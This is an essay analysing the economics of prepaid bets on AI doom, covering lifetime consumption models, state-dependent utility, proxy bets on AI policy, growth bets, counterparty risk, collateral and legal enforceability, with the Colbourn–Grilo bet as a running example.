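### Playing to your outs

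The reader who invented the vacation-home deal would tell Alice to ignore doom altogether. Their argument borrows the idea of "playing to your outs" from card games. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, an essay about staying motivated to work on AI risk, explains it with *Magic: The Gathering*. When a player is far behind, limiting the damage usually just means losing more slowly, so it is better to work out which cards could still win and play as if one of them were coming, even if that is unlikely.

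The argument, applied to money, is that you should plan for the world in which humanity survives, because nothing you did will have mattered if it goes extinct. In the world where humanity survives, the prepaid bet is bad for the pessimist, who pays back more than they received.

In the model, this means giving no weight to the years before doom if doom follows them. The pessimist then maximises

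(1 − d)u(c0) + (1 − d)u(c1).

Since 1 − d multiplies both terms, it doesn't change the best plan. Alice goes back to spending $100,000 a year, even if she is 99% sure the world will end.

But a person who dies in five years has still lived those five years, whereas a *Magic* player who loses gets no credit for enjoying the first five turns. If death made everything before it worthless, a patient with a year to live would have no reason to prefer a good year to a miserable one, and neither would anyone else, since we all die eventually. If Alice gave the years before doom even half their normal weight in the worlds where it comes, her best plan would be to spend about $143,000 a year and then $95,000.

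The reader also argued that playing to your outs makes sense as an evolutionary strategy. That may be so, because only survivors leave descendants, but a strategy can succeed in evolution without being good for the person whose money it is.

The advice is better suited to aims that depend on survival. Someone who cares only about leaving money to their grandchildren gets nothing if the world ends first, so they should plan for survival. The advice also suits the essay's subject, work to prevent extinction, where only the final result counts.

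As a rule of thumb for spending, ignoring the chance of doom does little harm to people with moderate fears. Alice loses only 3% by ignoring a 50% chance of doom in five years, and 0.05% by ignoring a 10% chance. But if the chance is 90%, she passes up a gain of 77% by ignoring it.

### Loans that death cancels

Economists worked out most of this model long before anyone bet on AI, because every saver might die with money in the bank. The standard treatment is Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965). According to Milevsky, in *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari*, Yaari was the first economist to add annuities, contracts that pay their owner an income until they die, to the usual model of saving over a lifetime.

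In *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, Milevsky (2011) describes Yaari's consumer as trying to maximise the benefit from consumption at each moment, adjusted for impatience and added up over a life of unknown length. A factor in the formula equals 1 while the person is alive and 0 afterwards, so consumption planned for after death adds nothing.

*On Uncertain Lifetimes*, a 1977 paper by the economists Robert Barro and James Friedman, divides life into periods and multiplies the benefit in each period by the chance of being alive then. In the two-date model, which is the shortest version of this, the chance of living through the first period is 1 and the chance of reaching the second is 1 − d.

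Yaari also considered a kind of debt that death cancels. The borrower receives money now and repays it with interest only if they live. A prepaid bet works the same way, except that the end of the world, rather than the borrower's death, cancels the debt.

A lender who makes many such loans knows that some borrowers will die owing money, and charges the others for it. If a borrower has a chance d of dying before the repayment date, the fair multiple is R/(1 − d), which is about 1.33 when R is 1.2 and d is 10%. At this price, the borrower gains nothing on average from the lender's risk. If we substitute R/(1 − d) for k in the two-date model, the chance of death cancels out, and the borrower divides their spending between the two dates in the same proportion as someone sure to live.

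An ordinary lender has to charge extra interest for the risk that a borrower dies, because the lender would still be alive and short of money. That reason doesn't apply to doom, which would kill the lender too. Widespread fear of doom would still push up market rates, as Chow and colleagues argue, but a lender who thinks doom is almost impossible would charge almost nothing extra for it.

A pessimist who can borrow at the ordinary market rate can therefore take on a debt that doom would cancel, and pays almost nothing for the cancellation. An optimist who asks for a multiple above R is charging extra for that cancellation.

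## What the repayment costs if the world survives

Whatever an optimist charges for a prepaid bet, the pessimist pays only if the world survives. Yudkowsky promised to repay Caplan $200 in 2030, adjusted for consumer prices, so he can tell roughly how many goods he would give up, but not how much he would miss them. He may hardly notice the loss if AI has made everyone rich by then, but if it has destroyed his income, $200 could be a month's food.

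Economists disagree widely about life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys their models and finds that the results depend heavily on the assumptions. One study in the survey, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, describes separate scenarios in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse. So a pessimist deciding whether to bet needs to consider what a dollar would be worth in each of several worlds where humanity survives.

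### Ordinary life and abundance

If life goes on as usual and the pessimist's consumption stays the same, a dollar on the repayment date is worth about as much to them as a dollar today. Under logarithmic utility, it is worth half as much to a student whose consumption will double, and twice as much to someone who will retire on half their present spending. Pessimists who spend heavily because they expect doom will be poorer if life goes on, so each dollar they repay will be worth more to them.

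Repayment would cost the pessimist less in a world of abundance. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Elon Musk thinks AI and robots will make retirement savings irrelevant. If he is right, repaying double would cost the pessimist almost nothing. iter.ca uses "doom" to mean either the end of the world or a utopia without money, because a debt stops mattering in both.

Counting both doom and worlds where money is worthless changes who should accept a bet. If only doom counts, a pessimist with k = 2 needs to think doom is more than 50% likely. But someone who puts doom at 10% and a wonderful future where money is worthless at 45% should also accept, because they think the repayment is 55% likely not to matter.

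People disagree about whether abundance would make money worthless. In the comments under *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay about the power of wealth once AI can replace workers, one reader argued that moving from a nice house to a cheap apartment to save money changes your life a lot, while owning half a planet instead of a whole one would change it very little if you had superintelligent servants either way. Another reader answered that the second half would matter if it paid for a life twice as long. A third expected people to buy more intelligence, energy and happiness for themselves, which no billionaire can do today.

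New products help keep money useful as people get richer. In 1990, for example, no amount of money could buy a smartphone. But a commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* points out that new goods have historically only slowed the fall in marginal utility, not reversed it. So for ordinary personal spending, a dollar in a very rich world is probably worth much less than a dollar now, though more than zero. The exception is someone whose ambitions grow with the available resources, such as a person who wants to settle as many galaxies as possible.

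### When the money would have multiplied

AI might also make investments grow very fast. Suppose a pessimist has $100,000 and must repay $20,000 just before a boom in which every invested dollar grows tenfold. They end up with $800,000 instead of $1 million, so the repayment seems to have cost them $200,000.

With logarithmic utility, though, the boom doesn't make the repayment hurt any more. If W is the pessimist's wealth and every dollar grows to M dollars, the benefit is

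log(MW) = log M + log W.

The boom adds log M to the pessimist's utility however much they have repaid. Repaying $20,000 leaves them a fifth poorer with or without the boom, and under this assumption the harm depends only on that proportion. If the value of an extra dollar falls faster as consumption rises, so that doubling consumption cuts it to a quarter, the repayment hurts only a tenth as much after a tenfold boom as it would without one.

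High returns do raise the cost for some people. Someone on a fixed pension with only small investments wouldn't be much richer after the boom, so the lost growth would still matter to them. It would also matter to a donor who thinks the millionth dollar given to a cause does as much good as the first, and for that donor the repayment is ten times as expensive.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives a different reason to value money before AI takes over. In his model, AI replaces all human labour at an uncertain date, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The income that workers used to earn goes to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share depends on how much capital it owns when the AI arrives. If every other household has average wealth, one household's share of AI labour, compared with the average, is

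(its capital / average capital)^λ.

The parameter λ (lambda) measures how much a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. At λ = 0, every household gets the same share. At λ = 1, a household with 10% less capital gets 10% less AI labour, and it keeps that smaller share permanently.

In the model, capital earns 36% of all income and labour 64%. A household that is 10% short of capital when AI arrives therefore loses about 3.6% of its income if λ is 0, 10% if λ is 1, and 16% if λ is 2. A pessimist who spends the optimist's money and then sells investments to repay the debt a year before AI arrives could be permanently poorer.

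If AI arrives before the repayment is due, the pessimist could still be holding the optimist's money as capital and claim a larger share, because Maresca's formula includes capital but not debts. That would be a good reason to borrow, but it is unrelated to doom, which the model does not include.

Maresca's results are hard to take literally. With λ = 1, one-year interest rates rise to about 10% or 16%, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival he uses, compared with about 3% when wealth brings no advantage. Households save around 80% of output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each saves more to get ahead of the others, but none gets ahead when all of them do it. He also chooses λ rather than estimating it, and leaves open whether markets or politics would divide up the AI labour. Still, the formula describes a real possibility, and anyone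 who takes it seriously should hesitate to give up capital shortly before they expect AI to replace workers.

### When wages collapse

A repayment hurts most in a world where AI has made the economy richer but the pessimist poorer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote from Chen's specification, models such a world. Total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share is halved, so it consumes 25% less. The model assumes that people strongly dislike losses, with marginal utility inversely proportional to the fourth power of consumption. A dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before. With logarithmic utility, it would be worth only 1.33 times as much.

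The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explains why wages might stop rising as capital grows. Workers have shared in the growth of capital because hammers lose value when there are too few people to use them, so having more hammers makes labor more valuable. Once robots can use the hammers, growth in capital no longer raises wages this way, and people who already own capital can keep getting richer without workers.

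Savings also have to survive the change to be precious in such a world. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) lists some of this argument's unstated assumptions, including that humans survive, that they still hold most of the capital, and that everyone still respects property claims of any size. If a government pays everyone a generous income, or if AI systems ignore human ownership, a dollar saved in 2026 could be worth very little.

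A collapse in wages would be most dangerous for a pessimist who has no savings and plans to repay out of future earnings. If AI cut that person's salary from $50,000 to $30,000, a debt of $36,400 would be more than a year's pay. Many people could not repay that from savings. In a survey cited by Fortune, fewer than half of respondents said their savings could cover an expense of $2,000 or more.

### A condition for several futures

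The two-date model treats all survival worlds as one. To separate them, let p_s be the pessimist's probability of a particular survival world, s, and let u′(c_s) be the marginal utility of money in that world on the repayment date. A small prepaid bet makes the pessimist better off when

u′(c0) > k × Σ p_s u′(c_s).

The symbol Σ means that you multiply each survival world's probability by the marginal utility in that world and add up the results. The probabilities add up to 1 − d.

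This applies to someone who has no cheaper way to get money. A pessimist with savings should still compare the bet with spending those savings. But if returns on the savings differ across the scenarios in which the world survives, they need an average return that weights each scenario by its probability times the value of money in it.

Suppose a saver thinks two survival worlds are equally likely. In a boom, their investments grow fivefold and an extra dollar is worth 0.2 to them. In an ordinary world, their investments don't grow and an extra dollar is worth 1. The plain average return is a factor of 3, so borrowing at k = 2 looks cheap. But the average weighted by the value of a dollar is only about 1.67, because most of the growth comes when the saver needs it least. Since 1.67 is less than 2, they should use their savings and refuse the bet. Colbourn, who expected his investments to more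 than double if the world survived, would have needed the weighted average to judge his bet with Grilo.

### Two people who agree about doom

Ruth and Owen both think doom is 30% likely, and an optimist offers each a small prepaid bet with k = 2. Neither has savings or another way to borrow. They agree on what a dollar would be worth in each survival world, but Ruth expects AI to make people rich and Owen worries that it will take his job.

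| Survival world | Value of a dollar there | Ruth's probability | Owen's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary life | 1 | 20% | 30% |
| Abundance | 0.1 | 45% | 10% |
| Collapsed wages | 3 | 5% | 30% |

By the simple count, each of them expects to repay $1.40 for every dollar received, so both should refuse. The fuller condition gives Ruth

2 × (0.20 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 3) = 0.79.

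She gains something worth $1 to her today at an expected cost of 79 cents, so she should accept. Owen's expected cost is $2.42, so he should refuse. He shouldn't even take an interest-free loan to spend now, because the money is likely to be worth more to him later.

Ruth could accept k = 2 at any doom probability above about 11%, if her survival worlds kept the same proportions. Owen would need a probability above 71%. A spectator who knew only the simple threshold of 50% would wrongly conclude from Ruth's acceptance that she was more afraid of doom than Owen.

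### What the odds can't reveal

An expected-utility calculation multiplies the probability a person gives each state of the world by the value of money to them in that state. Someone who watches the person bet can learn the product but, as the economist Jacques Drèze explains, can't identify the two factors separately. Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, and Drèze worked on it from the 1950s.

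Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, illustrates the problem with an election expert who believes a certain candidate will win but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she wouldn't care about her winnings. She therefore won't bet on him at any odds, and anyone who reads her bets as forecasts will think she expects him to lose.

Baccelli also discusses Mr. Smith, whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. The economist Robert Aumann described the case in a letter to Leonard Savage, whose theory derives a person's probabilities from their choices. Suppose Mr. Smith thinks the chances are even, but he would enjoy money only half as much without her. Multiplying each probability by the value he places on money gives 0.5 × 1 for success and 0.5 × 0.5 for failure, so he will bet as if success were twice as likely as failure, or 67% likely.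 If her death would make money worthless to him, he will bet as if she were certain to live. In both cases his choices satisfy all of Savage's conditions for a consistent bettor, so an observer who mistakes his betting odds for his beliefs can't discover the error from his bets.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the probabilities we infer from a person's bets can depend on the choice of currency. In their example, a bettor trades in two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state of the world. In a simpler version, a euro buys $1 in state A and $2 in state B, and the bettor will pay the same price for a dollar delivered only in A as for one delivered only in B. The bettor must then pay twice as much for a euro in B as for one in A. If we assume that a dollar is equally valuable in both states, these prices mean that the two states are equally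 likely. If we assume instead that a euro is equally valuable in both, the same prices mean that B is 67% likely.

Bets about AI have a similar difficulty. After a boom, repaying a fixed basket of goods would cost a very different amount from repaying a fixed share of the world's wealth. Caplan's bets adjust for consumer prices, so they use the basket. If the bettor cares more about their relative position in society, the basket won't have a constant value to them, and the probability inferred from the odds they accept will be wrong.

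Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, try to get around the problem by adding the preferences a person would have if the states had stated, imaginary probabilities. For example, you could ask Owen how he would choose between $1,000 today and $1,000 in 2030 if he were certain that wages would collapse. His answer shows what a dollar is worth to him in that world. If you know this for every survival world, you can work back from his bets to his probabilities for those worlds, and d is the remaining probability.

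But nobody can watch Owen make that imaginary choice. As Baccelli argues, a complete solution needs preferences that go beyond what people actually choose. Once you rely on Owen's answers to hypothetical questions, the bet loses much of its advantage over asking him how likely he thinks doom is.

Drèze tried to use only real choices. In his example, a sailor wants to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. He can take on a crew, which makes losing the mast less likely, or wait for tomorrow's forecast. Both change the probabilities, and how his choices respond helps to separate what he believes from what he values. *State-dependent utility and decision theory* (Drèze and Rustichini, 2000) describes applications of this kind of theory to life insurance and safety. The method is much harder to apply to doom, because most individuals can't noticeably change its probability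 and there is no official forecast of it.

### Betting where the money is useful

A proxy bet is a bet on some other event that is correlated with doom or survival and settles while people can still collect. The AI safety researcher Simon Lermen has proposed that pessimists bet on protective policies being adopted, such as an American moratorium on new data centres, a serious agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI, or a federal AI safety law. The pessimist then wins money if the policy passes, which makes them more likely to live to use it, and loses money if the policy fails, when the money is less likely to be useful anyway.

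The advantage can be large. Suppose a pessimist thinks a moratorium has a 20% chance of passing. She expects to live long enough to use her money with 80% probability if it passes and 30% if it doesn't. A contract that pays $1 if it passes is worth buying at a price q, in dollars, as long as

0.2 × 0.8 × (1 − q) > 0.8 × 0.3 × q,

which means any price below 40 cents. If survival didn't depend on the moratorium, she would pay at most 20 cents. She can trade with somebody who has no opinion about doom and simply thinks the moratorium is unlikely. Lermen also suggests betting with people who want fast AI development because they hope to own galaxies, since they want money most if no moratorium comes.

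The calculation assumes she would have kept the money until the contract settled. If she would otherwise have spent it on something worth the full price to her today, the contract is worth only 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 cents, and the bet looks bad at a price of 20 cents. Lermen's proposal therefore makes sense for money a pessimist is saving in case the world survives, while a prepaid bet is for someone who wants to spend more before doom.

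One reader objected that money may do the most good when policy is only partly successful, with decent laws passing or narrowly failing and work still to do. If excellent laws pass, the danger may be over, and if nothing comes close to passing, humanity may be doomed whatever anyone spends. You can't tell which way to bet on a moratorium unless you know whether it falls short of the point where money is most useful or goes past it.

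This objection is strong for someone who wants to use the money to prevent doom, but weaker for someone who wants to buy ordinary things, because a law that stopped dangerous AI would leave a normal economy in which to buy them. Even for that person, though, good policy could lead to safe superintelligence and abundance, and money would then matter less again. If the pessimist in the example thought a dollar would be worth 0.3 after a moratorium and 0.8 without one, she should pay less than 9 cents for the contract and bet against the policy at any higher price.

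Another objection is about incentives. A pessimist who stakes $100 on a moratorium has a reason to help pass it, but whoever takes the other side gets $100 if it fails, and so has a reason to block it. Neither incentive is likely to matter for a single $100 bet, but a large market in which lobbyists could trade would be more worrying. The pessimist also can't use the stake until the bet settles, which is a drawback if they could have given it to a campaign for the same law.

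Other readers suggested betting on signs of danger, such as an AI operating independently by 2030 or AI causing more than 0.001 deaths per 100,000 people by 2050 (about 80 deaths in a population of 8 billion). These bets can pay out while people are alive, but the pessimist wins in the more dangerous worlds, where they are less likely to enjoy the money for long, so they should demand better odds than they would based on their own probability alone.

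### Two bets on growth

The August 2026 bet, with $60,000 from MacAskill's side against $240,000 from Moll's, is about economic growth, and its terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* have no clause for extinction. If everyone died before the boom came, Moll's side would have nobody to collect from, so MacAskill's side would lose nothing.

Under the terms, MacAskill's side can't win just because the economy recovers from a recession. Growth counts only if output per person is 15% above its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier. If output per person fell by 30% and then rose by 20%, it would still be 16% below the old peak.

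A disaster that killed many people could count as explosive growth under the bet's terms, which divide output by the number of humans even if official statistics start counting AI systems as part of the population. If half of all Americans died while automated factories kept output at 60% of its peak, output per person would rise by 20%, enough to qualify.

If the economy booms, the bet settles as soon as official figures show enough growth, so the winners don't have to wait until 2034, when money may matter less. The amounts rise with consumer prices, which protects the winners against inflation but not against money becoming less useful as the country gets richer.

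*A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a Marginal Revolution post that sides with Moll, repeats the bet's break-even probability of 20%. That figure assumes that a dollar is worth the same with or without the boom. If the boom halved a dollar's value to someone on MacAskill's side, that person would need to think the boom more than 33% likely for the bet to be worth taking.

MacAskill may see it differently, because Moll would send his $40,000 of winnings to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks. If such work became twice as valuable per dollar during an AI boom, he would need a probability of only about 11%. If the money came too late to help, he would need more than 20%.

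Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, covers both good and bad upheavals. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both amounts are adjusted for consumer prices. To quadruple in 20 years, output would have to grow about 7.2% a year.

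Caplan, who is judging the bet, has promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as AI systems building things in space for their own purposes. A world in which such systems produced huge amounts and gave humans nothing would therefore count as a feast. If either man dies before the bet is settled, neither side has to pay, although one of Caplan's backup judges would still name a winner. Karnofsky would therefore win no money if humans went extinct, even though he would have been right about famine.

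In expected dollars, Karnofsky's side is worth taking if the combined chance of feast or famine is above 17%. But a dollar is worth less to a bettor in a feast than in a famine. Suppose the bettor's consumption follows world output. Under logarithmic utility, a dollar is then worth 0.25 of today's dollar after output quadruples and 2 of today's dollars after it halves. If they put feast at 15% and a survivable famine at 5%, the expected winnings are worth about $690 to them and the expected loss $800, so they should refuse. With those two probabilities reversed, the expected winnings are worth about $1,560 and they should accept, although the total chance of an upheaval is still 20%.

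## Making sure the winner gets paid

All these calculations assume that the loser pays. In a prepaid bet, the optimist pays years before the pessimist owes anything, so the optimist carries nearly all the counterparty risk, the chance that the other side doesn't pay. When Caplan (2017) announced his bet with Yudkowsky, a reader named Ted Sanders said it was really a bet on interest rates, the survival of the world, and whether both men or their estates would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it. He thought the last of these mattered most to the bet's expected value.

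### The chance of repayment an optimist needs

Let r be the chance that the pessimist pays in full if the world survives. For each dollar handed over, the optimist then expects rk dollars in that world, and could have had R dollars by investing in the market instead. The bet beats the market when

r > R/k.

The optimist's own probability of doom doesn't appear in the formula, because doom would wipe out the investments as well as the debt.

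Grilo made this calculation in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. With R at 1.20 and k at 2, he needed a 60% chance of repayment, and he expected the chance to be much higher. He preferred to have the money sent straight to a charity, because a payment to him would be taxed at 10%, which would have raised the chance he needed to 67%.

Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky leaves much less room for default. If the market returns 5% a year after inflation, Caplan needs a 94% chance of being repaid, so even a modest risk that someone forgets would make the bet a bad deal for him. At a 2% return, he needs only a 65% chance.

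An optimist who has doubts can ask for a higher multiple, but honest pessimists then pay for the optimist's distrust. If the optimist charges just enough to cover the risk, k equals R/r. Put that into the pessimist's break-even formula, d > 1 − R/k, and it becomes

d > 1 − r.

So if the optimist thinks there is a 40% chance of default, a pessimist who intends to pay must put the probability of doom above 40% for the bet to be worthwhile. Jones's prices on Econlib, $2 back with collateral and perhaps $4 without, imply even less trust. If the collateral makes repayment certain, an optimist who thinks an unsecured pessimist has a 50% chance of paying would find the two prices equally attractive.

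Raising k helps only up to a point. Someone who doesn't plan to repay will readily promise ten times the money, so very steep terms mostly drive away honest people. Jones hoped that lawyers and insurance companies could provide the trust needed, and noted that Lloyd's already insures against holes-in-one, so insurers have experience paying out on good events. But an insurer that guaranteed the repayment would still have to collect the money from the pessimist.

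### The pessimist with nothing left

The better a bet is for the pessimist, the harder it will be to repay. If the worker with no savings and a $50,000 salary made the best bet for a doom probability of 60%, they would owe about $7,100. At 90%, they would owe about five times as much.

A person who acts on near-certainty of doom will have spent everything by the due date. Lawyers call such a debtor "judgment-proof", because a creditor can win in court and still collect nothing. Binding the heirs doesn't help. Yudkowsky's main heir must pay Caplan only if they inherited more than $200, so if a pessimist on the same terms spent everything and died in 2029, nobody would be liable for the debt.

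Locking up the whole repayment would defeat the pessimist's purpose, but partial collateral can sometimes help. Suppose an optimist pays $10,000 for a promise of $20,000, needs a 60% chance of repayment, and thinks the chance is only 50%. The pessimist locks up $3,333 in a fund that grows by 20%. The optimist is now sure of $4,000 and has a 50% chance of the other $16,000. That averages $12,000, the same as the optimist would get by investing the $10,000 in the market. The pessimist still has about $6,700 extra to spend.

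This is enough only if the optimist's doubts about being paid are small. If the optimist expected to get only the collateral, the pessimist would have to lock up the entire $10,000.

### Reputation

People who make public bets usually rely on each other's reputations. The terms of the August 2026 growth bet, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, rule out escrow and describe the bet as "an honor commitment backed by reputation". One of the bettors, Andrew Ho, could owe $200,000. But nobody in that bet has received money in advance, and neither prediction implies that the loser's reputation will soon be worthless.

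Colbourn also wanted to rely on his reputation, which he said he valued more than the amounts at stake, though he accepted that he couldn't expect people to take his word for it. He was willing to go as high as $250,000, and said he could sell his rental house to pay as a last resort.

A purely self-interested person will repay a debt to protect their reputation only if that reputation is worth more to them than the debt. At k = 2, a pessimist who receives $250,000 owes $500,000, and few people value their reputation that highly. Reputation could much more easily secure Grilo's €20,000. Colbourn told him that he rarely held much cash, but guessed that his net worth in 2027 would be between $500,000 and $100 million, "assuming no AI-related craziness". That estimate is reassuring if 2028 is an ordinary year, but less so if AI has upset the markets.

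Several other people offered to bet against Colbourn in the comments under Grilo's post, one for up to six figures. Colbourn said he was discussing similar amounts with a couple of people, but that guaranteeing his payment was proving quite difficult. He suspected that nobody had ever made large bets of this kind with a stranger.

### A house, an escrow account or a crypto contract

One person was interested in taking the optimist's side for $1,000 to $10,000 if Colbourn secured the bet against something like a building. Colbourn had a house in Manchester that he rented out through Airbnb. He could have kept collecting the rent until the deadline, so if the world ended, he would have lost little by pledging the house. But he had heard that a contract with the house as collateral probably wouldn't be enforceable.

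Securing the bet with a house raises practical difficulties. An agreement that lets one person take another's house over an unpaid debt looks a lot like a mortgage, whatever the two call it, so it may need a mortgage's formal paperwork. It could also break a legal limit on interest, since doubling the money in five years means 14.9% a year. Any bank with an earlier claim on the house gets paid first, and in many places it is hard to force the sale of a home while the owner lives there. Few people would pay lawyers to sort all this out for a $10,000 bet.

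With escrow, a neutral third party holds the money until the due date. Colbourn objected that both sides would have to trust that third party and that his funds would be tied up. He also preferred to hold cryptocurrency, which complicated matters.

A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves money automatically, could replace the third party. It could pay the optimist on the agreed date without checking whether the world had ended, because nobody would be left to object if it had. The bettors would still have to trust the program. The cryptocurrency it held could also collapse in price, so Colbourn expected to need a deposit far larger than the debt. To cover $20,000 after a 75% fall in price, he would have to deposit $80,000, and he couldn't use any of it in the meantime.

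### Paying out of later income

A pessimist who has spent everything could be given time to earn the money. The bet might end on 1 January 2030, for example, with payment due a year later. The pessimist can then spend all their savings by the time the bet ends without planning to default.

The delay itself makes little difference to the optimist. An extra year at 5% would have raised Grilo's required chance of repayment from 60% to about 63%. The bigger problem is still that the pessimist has to repay the money from wages they haven't earned yet. Someone who earns $50,000 and owes $20,000 must pay 40% of a year's pre-tax income for something they enjoyed years ago. If they go bankrupt instead, the optimist may get very little.

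### Paying a charity

Colbourn thought that making both payments as donations made trust easier, and Grilo gave reasons for this. He already donated a few thousand dollars a year, until recently mostly to AI safety, so sending €10,000 to PauseAI felt much like another large donation. It was also easier to justify to his family. He took Colbourn's altruistic motive as a sign that Colbourn would pay if he lost.

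That last point is evidence about Colbourn's character, but a donation gives the optimist no more power to collect. Its main effect is to make a default less painful. Suppose an optimist thinks a dollar for the pessimist's charity does a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own favourite cause. The required chance of repayment becomes

(R − 0.25)/k,

which is about 48% on Grilo's terms instead of 60%. An optimist who thinks the pessimist's charity is useless, or harmful, gets no such comfort. Colbourn had hoped to bet with exactly that sort of person, someone who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible.

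### Would a court enforce it?

Under Part 17 of the Gambling Act 2005, a contract's connection with gambling "shall not prevent its enforcement" in Great Britain, though a court can still refuse to enforce it if it is unlawful on other grounds. Part 17 also repealed a 1710 rule that voided any security given for gambling winnings. So if a contract over Colbourn's Manchester house would fail under British law, it would have to be for a reason other than being a bet, such as the rules on mortgages.

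Other countries give the winner less help. In Portugal, a lawful wager normally creates only a "natural obligation", which means the winner can't sue for the money, but a loser who has paid can't demand it back. This rule treats both sides of a football bet alike if neither pays until the match is over, but it favors the pessimist in a prepaid bet. The pessimist already has the optimist's money and can keep it, and the optimist can't sue if the pessimist refuses to pay.

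In the United States, whether a bet is legally enforceable depends on the state. New York, for instance, treats bets on uncertain events as void. This makes no practical difference to Caplan, because suing over $200 or $500 would cost more than he could win. He announced no security for his 2026 bet with Colbourn.

Some bettors have tried to avoid the problem by making gifts instead of a bet. The forum user bruce (2025) describes one such arrangement in *Legal template for conditional gift deed*. Bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, a charity Colbourn chose. Separately, Colbourn promised to give bruce, or a charity of bruce's choice, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Colbourn owes each payment only if more than a billion biological humans are alive when it is due.

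In English law and the systems that grew out of it, courts usually won't enforce a promise to give money away, because the recipient has given nothing in return. But a court can enforce the promise if the person makes it in a deed, a formal document that they sign in front of a witness.

Colbourn owes bruce only 1.5 times the gift in total, but because a large part is due early, the yearly rate is still about 21%, almost the same as Grilo's. If the market returns 5%, and Colbourn makes either both payments or neither, bruce needs a 74% chance of repayment to do as well as the market. The early payment also lets bruce find out well before 2028 if Colbourn is unwilling or unable to pay.

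The population condition adds a small risk for bruce, because a disaster that left 900 million people alive would cancel the debt even if he survived. Nick Laing, who offered a similar deal at half the size, was willing to set the threshold at 5 billion. He doubted the higher number would make much difference, because a disaster that killed 3 billion people would probably kill most of the rest.

bruce published the template because doubts about enforcement seemed to be holding such deals back, but chose the deed for convenience rather than legal strength and promises nothing about how it would fare in court. Its weak point is that the two gifts obviously depend on each other. A judge could decide that they add up to a wager, which wouldn't matter much in Britain but might elsewhere.

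### Should a sincere pessimist default?

Even a perfect contract can't make a debtor pay money they don't have, and Sasha, a commenter under Grilo's post, argued that a sincere pessimist has no good reason to stay able to pay. Someone who thinks the world will end in under four years expects a damaged reputation to hurt them only for a short time. An altruist who thinks so seems to have even more reason to spend everything, because extra money might help prevent extinction, and they can sort out their reputation in the unlikely event that everyone survives. Sasha concluded that it would be irrational for anyone to accept such a bet with him in good faith.

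Colbourn rejected this on moral grounds. He put the chance of doom at about 60%, but said that even at 90% he wouldn't behave that way, because people "burning the commons for short term gain" had created the danger from AI. He had said earlier that only an "immoral sociopath" could take the bet without considering the disgrace of not paying.

His 60% estimate of extinction gives him as much reason to keep his word as his morals do, because it leaves a 40% chance that he will be alive in 2028 among people who know whether he kept it. He would be foolish to plan as if that couldn't happen, and breaking his word would also end any chance of making another bet.

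When the debt falls due, the world still exists, so the pessimist's incentive to pay depends on how much longer they now expect it to last, not on their original forecast. Suppose they owe $20,000 and a good reputation is worth $5,000 a year to them. If they think the yearly chance of doom is 5%, they can expect about 20 more years, over which their reputation is worth $100,000, so they should pay even if they are entirely selfish. If they think the chance is 40%, they can expect only two and a half more years, over which it is worth $12,500, so a selfish person would keep the money. Defaulting becomes the better choice for a selfish person once they put the yearly chance above 25%.

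So an optimist should worry most about a pessimist who reaches the deadline convinced that doom is still coming. Grilo had considered that Colbourn might keep the money to go on fighting AI risk, but he went ahead because he expected the world to look about as dangerous in 2028 as it did in 2024, in which case Colbourn wouldn't be much more frightened than when he signed. Similarly, Sam, a reader of Caplan's 2017 announcement, thought the risk that Yudkowsky wouldn't pay was tied to his belief in doom, and expected Caplan to reassess that risk as the danger became clearer.

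Sasha's argument is right about someone who is nearly certain of doom, expects it soon even after the deadline has passed, and doesn't mind breaking promises. An optimist can't always spot such a person, who would sign the same contract as everyone else. But a pessimist who thinks survival is a real possibility has ordinary reasons to pay, and under his terms Grilo could have been cheated by four in ten such debtors and still broken even.

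## Using the money to reduce the risk

A pessimist who wants to prevent doom can make better use of an optimist's money than one who wants to enjoy the time left. Few people could spend half a million dollars well on themselves in a day. A campaign group can start using a large donation as soon as it arrives, and its second €10,000 probably does about as much good as its first. So the rapid fall in marginal utility that people face when they spend on themselves limits this kind of bet much less.

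Greg Colbourn wanted money to reduce the risk of AI doom. In *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* (2023), he called for a global stop to the development of the most advanced AI until there was a consensus that it was safe. He thought AGI was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom.

### The bet with Grilo

In a reply in the comments under *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, Vasco Grilo calculated when the probability of doom would reach 50%. Suppose AGI has a 75% chance of arriving within five years, spread evenly over that time, and a 90% chance of killing everyone if it does. The probability of doom then grows by 13.5 percentage points a year and reaches 50% after 3.7 years. Grilo asked whether Colbourn agreed with that date and offered him a bet like the one between Caplan and Yudkowsky.

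Colbourn had been offering something similar on the social network X for nearly a year. Anyone could give him up to $250,000 and get double back in five years, but he had found only one taker, for about $30. He had also tried to interest Caplan, who didn't bet with him until 2026.

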